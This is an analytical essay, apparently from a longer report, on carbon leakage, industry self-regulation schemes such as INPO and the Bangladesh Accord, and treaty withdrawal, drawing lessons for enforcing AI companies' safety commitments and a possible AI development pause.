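The EU imported 17.6 percent less flat and long steel in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *EU's flats and longs imports fall in January-September 2026* (Silva, 2026). But EUROMETAL's *EUROFER* (2026) puts the fall at only 5 percent for the first half of the year once semi-finished steel is included. The EU also introduced a separate measure to protect its steelmakers in the summer, and the industry credits that measure with restoring confidence, according to EUROMETAL's *European steel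 industry brings 10 million tons of capacity back* (2026). Imports of flat steel from China rose by 71 percent, which is hard to explain if the carbon charge was the main influence, since most Chinese mills burn coal. It is too early to say whether the charge has reduced leakage.

The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) may be encouraging other countries to price carbon, because any carbon price a foreign producer has paid at home is deducted from the charge. In November the European Commission set rules for this deduction and explicitly included Turkey's carbon market (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). If governments respond by adopting carbon prices of their own, carbon pricing will spread to more countries instead of pushing emissions to places with weaker rules.

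The charge has two gaps. It doesn't help European steelmakers compete abroad with rivals who pay nothing for carbon, so the economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl warn that it could protect exporters less than free permits did (Haas, 2026, *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*). The charge also covers steel but not most products made from it, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making its machines outside the EU and importing them finished. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. That would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*).

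### What carries over to AI

Heavy industry mostly stayed in Europe because moving was expensive and complying cost little. Shipowners could cheaply register their ships under another country's flag, and the owners of more than half the fleet did. Shipping standards survived because ships still had to visit ports where governments could inspect them, and those governments acted together.

Large AI data centres are as hard to move as steelworks, and their owners have to keep ordering new chips. Ordering chips and selling AI in a regulated market are both a little like a ship calling at a port, where authorities can enforce rules. But strict chip controls could have the same side effect as oil sanctions if they give Chinese chipmakers enough customers to support a separate supply.

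The evidence on investment is more relevant to AI than the reassuring evidence on trade. A steelworks lasts for decades, so most of the industry stays where it is even if every new plant is built elsewhere. But AI computing power is growing so quickly that if companies built all their new data centres outside a regulated area, most of the world's capacity could be outside it within a couple of years.

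The comparison fails for model weights because a foreign mill has to make each tonne of steel and ship it through customs, while a model can be downloaded without passing any checkpoint. A company that uses a model only for its own research is much like a tanker that never enters a port where ships are inspected. The comparison also fails for researchers, who can change employers far more easily than a steelworks can move to another country.

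A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a policy with 14 percent leakage still delivers 86 percent of its benefit. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, rules that covered 86 percent of AI development might remove much less than 86 percent of the danger. The shadow fleet is a closer parallel to AI, because one badly maintained tanker can ruin a coastline however well the other ships are run.

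## Whether industries that police themselves change their behaviour

Ships became safer largely because ports and customers shut out unsafe ones. In other fields, companies or scientists have written their own rules and tried to make each other follow them, which is closer to what AI companies are doing. Four especially useful cases are American chemical companies, the owners of American nuclear plants, clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh, and biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974.

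### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. For example, a member could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

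Each company graded its own progress. The association could expel a member for breaking the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. A company that disliked the programme could also leave and carry on selling chemicals. It would keep some of the benefits of membership because, as Nash points out, a trade association's lobbying also helps companies that don't belong to it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used data from 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. The sample had 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

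King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each factory would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and type, and compared that with its actual emissions. They counted a company as improving if its factories' emissions fell relative to those of similar factories.

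By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but not in a stricter one that compared each company only with itself over time. The stricter analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore call the finding "weakly supported". They are more confident that the programme didn't make members improve faster.

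They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about 2. This gap was statistically significant in every version of the analysis, though the figures don't adjust for changes in companies' output. The programme may have contributed to the gap by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, so a member could truthfully report large reductions even if the programme had no effect.

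Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. These companies might have joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, in which case they would have improved slowly even without joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at a company's other factories. If local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its factory in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. In the published version of their study, membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. An earlier draft found an increase in only some of the calculations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one factory doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

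The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 factories, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, still showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. As with AI companies' promises, members seem to have done more where compliance also helped them.

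The association changed the programme in 2002, after research had cast doubt on it, and told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 outside auditors had to certify each member's system. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 factories from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 factories.

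The auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing its goals, but they didn't require it to emit less. An AI company could pass a similar audit by showing that it follows its safety framework, even if the framework is weak.

Responsible Care helped its members financially. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt others in the industry, and that this effect shrank after the programme began. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the programme a financial success and worries that such schemes may gain "undue credence" with regulators. If investors and officials scrutinise a company less because it has joined, it can face less pressure to improve.

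### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the owners of American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how it worked in 2010:

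1. About 20 inspectors examine each site every two years. A third of them are permanent staff, and the others are on loan from the industry, but never from the plant's own company.
2. They analyse the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site and then write a report. The owner must explain how it will fix any problems.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reads out every grade in a private room to the chief executives of all 26 companies. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
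4. The industry's shared insurer sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight.
5. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at a plant.

INPO pays its staff about as much as the industry does, which deals with Karpf's worry that badly paid evaluators will leave to work for the companies they inspect.

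Reactor owners had little chance of escaping regulation, because a reactor can't move to another country and nobody may run one in the United States without the regulator's permission. Utilities also competed with each other much less than AI companies do, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. An accident anywhere could lead to stricter rules or closures everywhere, which is why Rees titled the standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees considers the industry's self-regulation through INPO a surprising success.

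Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, according to Wallace, but a review by senior executives ended up strengthening it. Its best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded to the NRC a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate (Austin 1988). INPO had warned the company about falling standards after an inspection in December 1984. It gave the plant its lowest grade a year later and its second-lowest in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

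The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. But according to Pate's letter, General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to improve conduct in the control room reported the operators to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act. INPO's worst grade is supposed to lead to a shutdown, yet the plant ran for more than a year after receiving it. INPO found the underlying problem early, but the plant shut down only after whistleblowers and a regulator intervened.

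INPO had more effect on what happened next. It condemned the recovery plan, and Pate wrote to the company's board of directors, blaming senior management. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs.

Reactor performance improved greatly over the following decades. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's head, James Ellis, said that a typical American reactor had produced 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. A reactor running at 91 percent sells 44 percent more electricity than one at 63 percent, so owners had good financial reasons to follow much of INPO's advice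 anyway.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the government's, because both kinds of pressure grew at about the same time. Rust and Rothwell's *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (1995) treats Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in federal safety regulation. Critics thought the regulator was weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had in effect left the industry to regulate itself. But the NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, so owners couldn't assume it would never act.

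INPO's record also includes failures. Its standards are meant to be stricter than the government's, so it should catch a declining plant before the plant breaks any federal rule. Lochbaum (2008) points to shutdowns of more than a year at plants such as Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook as evidence that it often hasn't. Ellis himself wrote in slides for a later presentation that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

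### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had relied on voluntary codes of conduct and private auditors, some of whom had visited factories in the building. The next month, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories.

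The Accord was a five-year contract. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask an ordinary court to enforce the result.

The unions brought two such cases in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, against brands whose names remain secret. Both brands settled after the arbitrators agreed to hear the cases. One paid $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at more than 150 factories. Two cases is a small number for more than 200 brands, but they showed that the unions were willing to take brands to arbitration.

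By the time the contract ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. The repairs included fire doors, safer wiring and stronger columns, and could cost a factory hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The clothing trade is highly mobile. A brand can move its orders to Vietnam, and a factory can look for less demanding customers. The Accord made it much harder for factories to find such customers. Suppose repairs cost a factory $300,000, and it earns $20,000 a year from each of ten brands. If one brand leaves over safety, the factory loses $20,000 a year and can probably replace the orders. If all ten leave together, it loses $200,000 a year, so within two years refusing the repairs has cost more than making them. Brands could still leave Bangladesh, but the Accord asked them to keep buying there for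 at least the first two years, and meeting its standards cost them little compared with moving their supply chains.

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and cut off those that refused repairs, but unions didn't have an equal role in running it and couldn't take its members to arbitration over their suppliers' safety. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs, although critics had expected it to achieve less than its rival.

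That figure doesn't show that the weaker promise worked better. The Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories, measured progress differently and finished later. The two schemes also shared hundreds of suppliers, so some factories that counted towards the Alliance's total were also under pressure from the Accord. Still, the comparison doesn't clearly show that arbitration sped up repairs. Factory owners may have been more concerned about losing many customers at once, which both schemes threatened. Progress was much slower at factories that sold to neither group and answered only to the government's programme, although they also tended to be smaller and poorer.

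The Bangladeshi government did not drive the Accord. Its inspectors had been too few and too weak to prevent the collapse, and the country's courts later ordered the Accord's local office to close. A new body, which factory owners help run, took over the inspections in 2020.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, but held back when colleagues warned that the altered bacterium might spread. After scientists at a 1973 conference raised wider concerns, the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee.

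In July 1974 the committee published a letter in leading scientific journals asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The signatories included several leaders of the field, who were giving up experiments of their own.

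No one is known to have broken the pause, though nobody was inspecting laboratories. It was easier to keep because few groups had mastered the technique and they knew each other. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main tools, a small ring of bacterial DNA, also asked people who wanted a copy to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments. Academics also had little to gain from a secret experiment, since they get credit only by publishing. An AI company has more to gain from a hidden breach because it can earn money from a model without revealing its training methods.

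The pause also lasted only seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that others would write the rules if they didn't. Researchers had lost some time, but they expected to return to the same work.

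In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into formal guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned some experiments. An institution that broke them could lose its federal money. A researcher who moved to another American university would usually still need NIH funding there.

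Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, which gave them some advantages, although most said they followed them. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a private company, made human insulin first by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't restrict. Other countries had their own rules, and some American cities also acted. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

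Going abroad didn't always let researchers escape the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. His career still depended on American money, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding when it found out.

### Lack of exits or fear of regulation

Two common explanations for why self-policing sometimes works are that participants comply because they can't take their business elsewhere, or because they fear that a government will punish them or impose something worse. The table shows how the four schemes differed.

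| Scheme | Ease of leaving | Who could detect a breach | Cost of complying | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Easy | At first only the company itself, later auditors of its procedures | Largely up to each company | Threat of new laws, but no part in the scheme |
| INPO | Almost impossible | Visiting inspectors, the regulator and staff | High, but better-run plants earned more | A regulator that could close plants |
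| Bangladesh Accord | Hard for factories, easier for brands | Independent engineers | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars per factory | Weak inspectors, but foreign courts could enforce the contract |
| DNA pause | Hard for most American academics | Colleagues and readers of journals | A few months' delay | A federal funder and the threat of new laws |

We can't tell from INPO which explanation is right, because its members had no outside options and also faced a powerful regulator. The DNA pause has the same problem, because American biologists depended on the NIH for money and the NIH was also the body most likely to write rules for them.

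The Accord makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Factories made expensive repairs although their own government hardly threatened them, which suggests that removing outside options can work without a strong regulator. The brands did this themselves by agreeing that they would all stop buying from a dangerous factory. They still needed a legal system to make their contract binding, but they didn't need it to set safety rules.

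Responsible Care supports the same conclusion. The chemical industry created the programme partly because it feared stricter laws after Bhopal, but members could leave easily and didn't cut pollution faster than non-members. A general fear of regulation evidently wasn't enough, though a more specific threat might have been. The government didn't punish companies for ignoring the programme's codes, whereas a nuclear operator that ignored INPO could expect the NRC to hear about it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

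A fifth case supports fear of regulation as the explanation. Coal-fired power stations are as immobile as nuclear ones, and some utilities own both. The National Commission recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the toxic ash from coal plants, and the industry adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Being unable to move didn't guarantee that this utility would be careful, though one failure can't show how carefully others behaved.

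The two explanations can be combined. Participants seem to comply when someone can take away something they need and can't replace, such as a reactor's permission to operate, most of a factory's customers or a scientist's grants. The chemical association could only revoke membership. By this reasoning, an AI industry body that can only expel companies would resemble Responsible Care. If cloud providers or insurers refused to deal with the companies it expelled, it would be closer to INPO.

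This combined explanation fits all five cases, but making it fit was easy because the results were already known. The cases also differ in cost, ease of detecting a breach and number of participants, so five are too few to show which difference mattered most. Responsible Care is the only one of the five with several statistical studies comparing its members with similar companies outside the scheme. The selection is probably too favourable as well, since historians are more likely to write about a scheme that worked or failed dramatically than about one that its members quietly forgot.

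## Whether treaties bind states that can leave

The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could take a clothing brand to court. Hardly anyone can do that to a country that breaks a treaty, because international courts usually can't judge a country without its consent. Most treaties also let their members leave. Countries still keep many of their treaty promises, and scholars disagree about why. The debate matters for AI companies because their promises mostly have no outside enforcer either.

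### What good compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that countries normally mean to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because they don't think anyone can test it. It isn't clear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against all the years in which it respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. But they give reasons to believe the assumption. A country doesn't have to sign a treaty that harms it, and years of negotiation usually bring the text closer to what the parties want. Once the treaty is in force, officials tend to follow it routinely, because they don't have time to reconsider every rule and anyone who wants to break one has to win over colleagues.

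Chayes and Chayes think that countries that fall short of their treaty commitments seldom do so on purpose. More often the wording is vague, the government lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than planned. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported how much of the main chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without help. Punishing them would have achieved little. On this view, it is better to clarify the rules, check progress openly and help countries that are struggling.

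Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that countries choose what to sign and may comply because their treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that have lost 75 percent of them play no more wrong notes at concerts than others. She overlooks that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it.

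In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, both return to 100 percent tariffs for some number of periods. The threat of two such periods is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If the countries discount the future by 5 percent per period, even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

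Several arms treaties fit this argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, by contrast, enforcement grew along with depth. A country that lost a trade dispute could once veto the ruling against it. Governments removed that veto when they agreed to much more demanding rules in the 1990s. (The new system has been weaker since December 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new judges left the appeals body unable to hear cases.)

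The evidence on oil tankers partly supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check, and nearly every owner complied. The new rule made breaches visible, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but ports could also detain a tanker that broke it, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and punishment seem to have worked together, and we can't tell from this case whether either would have been enough alone.

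### A promise to the IMF that countries can't take back

To find out whether a treaty changes behaviour, researchers need to know what its members would have done without it. The most thorough attempt to work this out concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday dealings with foreigners, so it can't, for instance, save dollars by blocking an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. Each country decides when to accept, and the IMF doesn't directly reward those that do or punish those that don't.

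Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that countries that accept the IMF's Article VIII keep their promise not to restrict payments in order to protect their reputations. She found that they were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that hadn't accepted it.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed, and other countries in 76 percent. But the IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so the gap may reflect which countries signed rather than any effect of signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing.

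Von Stein then estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, to account for unmeasured causes such as a government's commitment to open markets. Signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to bring restrictions back in its first year without them, but made almost no difference after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries, by attracting those that would have left payments unrestricted anyway.

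Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. A government may also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the change is partly an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without its correction for unmeasured causes, and the estimated effect rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. The correction therefore explained about a quarter of the gap between her result and the original estimate of 27 points. Most of the rest came from technical choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

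They also tried to match 66 countries that signed with non-signatories that had the same four-year record of restrictions, similar economies, and similar signs of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, countries that signed were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, though the margin of error is large, from 3.9 to 43.1 points. The method found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 countries, and it can't account for unmeasured differences.

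Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes fewer assumptions about them than von Stein's. They found that among countries that signed, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and that the effect lasted about a decade. The reduction would have been 10.5 points among countries that didn't sign, which suggests that they stayed out because they would have had to change more. So signing did constrain countries, as Simmons argued, but much of the difference between those that signed and those that didn't existed beforehand, as von Stein argued.

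The main estimates range from about 6 to 27 points, while the simple comparison gives 50. Comparing AI companies that signed a commitment with companies that didn't would probably exaggerate the effect in a similar way. The IMF case is also favourable because a country that has accepted Article VIII can't formally withdraw.

### What studies of other treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviews the evidence on treaties of every kind. The researchers searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

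Enforcement was the only feature negotiators control that seemed likely to make other treaties work better, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. This supports Downs and colleagues, but the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what countries regarded as normal, more than through slow legal processes, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's view.

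The enforcement result may have the same selection problem as the IMF studies. Governments are more willing to accept penalties if they already expect to comply, so treaties with penalties could do better even if nobody feared the penalties. The 224 studies can also cover only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. The review gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough, but it is weaker evidence that adding penalties would fix a failing treaty.

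### Why treaties let countries leave

A withdrawal clause sets out how a member can lawfully leave a treaty. Most require notice, and some also require reasons. The US–Soviet arms treaties let either country leave at short notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. He compares an exit clause to insurance because it makes a treaty safer to join, so more countries sign and they may accept more demanding terms. But the clause also makes each promise less reliable, and members can threaten to leave to get their way.

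Suppose a treaty would normally be worth 3 to a country, but the country sees a 20 percent chance that a new threat will make membership worth −20. If it can't leave, joining is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6, so it stays out. If it can leave as soon as the threat appears, joining is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it signs. The other members gain a partner, but one with a 20 percent chance of leaving, perhaps when they need it most.

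Notice periods remove part of the gain from leaving. In the earlier formula, a company that breaks its promise gets 5 once, while its rivals are still holding back, and then its outside option of 2.8 in each later round. If it has to announce its departure in advance, and its rivals stop holding back on the day it leaves, it never gets the 5. Leaving then gives it 2.8 a round and staying gives it 3, so it stays however impatient it is. Notice doesn't help if the outside option is worth more than 3, or if the company can cheat in secret.

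| Treaty | How a member can leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | One year's notice, after four years under its limits | Nobody |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | One year's notice, once the treaty had been in force for three years | Canada |
| Whaling convention | Notice by 1 January to leave on 30 June | Several countries, including Japan |
| Landmine treaty | Six months' notice, but no exit during a war | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland |
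| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Six months' notice, with reasons | United States |

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol but stayed in the Montreal Protocol, though the two treaties have almost the same withdrawal clause. The wording of the clause evidently mattered less than what a country could expect if it left.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. The same kind of penalty on outsiders made the full group stable in the earlier four-company example. Poorer members got extra time and, from the early 1990s, money towards their costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, so governments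 rarely had to use the trade limits.

Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. Most of the early cuts came before countries had ratified it, and they cite research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make them. This objection is stronger for the original 1987 treaty than for its later versions. The original target was to halve the use of CFCs, but by 1990 the members had agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and they later added many other chemicals. The world has since eliminated about 98 percent of the substances the treaty covers. However, substitutes were available and fairly cheap, so the trade limits don't explain all of this reduction.

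The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions. The United States signed but never ratified it, and faced no penalty for staying out. Canada promised to bring its greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave, saying that buying enough permits from abroad to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the 2008 to 2012 period ended.

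Kyoto had a penalty for members that missed their targets. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much had to make up 130 million in the next period. But a country could avoid this by leaving, as Canada did. Even without an exit clause, it could remain a member and refuse a target for the next period, which Japan and Russia did. A penalty that applies only if a country makes another commitment gives it a reason not to make one.

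The difference between the two treaties fits the outside option principle. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost trade in goods it wanted, while Canada avoided a large bill by leaving Kyoto. But replacing fossil fuels is also far more expensive than replacing CFCs. If the Kyoto Protocol had included trade limits, Canada might have stayed, or more countries might never have joined.

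### Whales and landmines

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to ban commercial whaling, and the ban took effect a few years later. Japan went on killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme didn't qualify. Japan left the commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

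Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission had less effect than critics had feared. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and kept to its own waters, with a quota of 383 whales for 2020. It had killed more than 600 in 2018, when it was still a member. One likely reason is that Japan still belonged to the UN treaty on the law of the sea, which requires countries to work through international organisations to conserve whales. Demand for whale meat had also fallen. Norway formally objected to the commission's ban on commercial whaling and hunts whales commercially as a member.

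Membership was also a poor predictor of the number of whales killed in earlier decades. Chayes and Chayes note that members fully obeyed the commission's quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. An AI company could likewise follow its own safety framework exactly and still cause a disaster if the framework's limits were too loose.

The landmine treaty of 1997 bans mines that people set off by stepping on them or coming close. It had more than 160 members by 2025, but Russia, China and the United States had never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine and mined large areas of it, five members that border Russia decided they might need mines themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

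Under the treaty, a country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out has to remain a member until the war ends. Ukraine decided to leave in 2025, but this rule meant its withdrawal couldn't take effect during the war. The five countries avoided the rule by leaving before any war reached them. A rule that blocks withdrawal during an emergency can therefore encourage members to leave as soon as an emergency looks possible.

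These withdrawals resemble what the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies allow. The five governments had kept their promise for years and withdrew because of what a country outside the treaty was doing. Anthropic's strictest promises to delay also lapse if one close competitor is careless. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the landmine treaty, so a threat from outside a treaty doesn't make every member leave.

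### The missile treaty that Anthropic used as a model

In June 2026 Anthropic named agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The main one is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

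By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched both sides destroy them and could visit former bases at short notice. Each country also kept a team permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory still made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of that missile looked much like part of a banned one, so American inspectors X-rayed some of what left the factory.

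Downs and colleagues accept that this treaty was deep and had no formal penalties, which makes it a difficult case for their argument. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so quickly that nobody can tell how many missiles it would have kept without the treaty.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Years of talks did not resolve the dispute. The United States gave notice in February 2019, left in August and tested a missile of the banned type the same month. It had also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build these missiles without limit.

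Ending the inspections probably made the dispute harder to resolve, but even though the United States was confident it had caught a breach, it had no good response. It could protest, or it could leave the treaty, which would free Russia from it as well. AI companies with embedded evaluators could face the same problem. If the evaluators found that one company was secretly training a model during a joint pause, the others would need a way to penalize it without ending the pause.

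An AI pause would be harder to check than the missile treaty and easier to reverse. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to check how the chips were being used. Countries in the missile treaty destroyed their weapons, and one that wanted them back had to spend years building new ones. A company that pauses keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and could start training again within days of leaving. Six months' notice would give the others some time to respond, but only if inspectors could make sure the company didn't resume training before the notice period ended.

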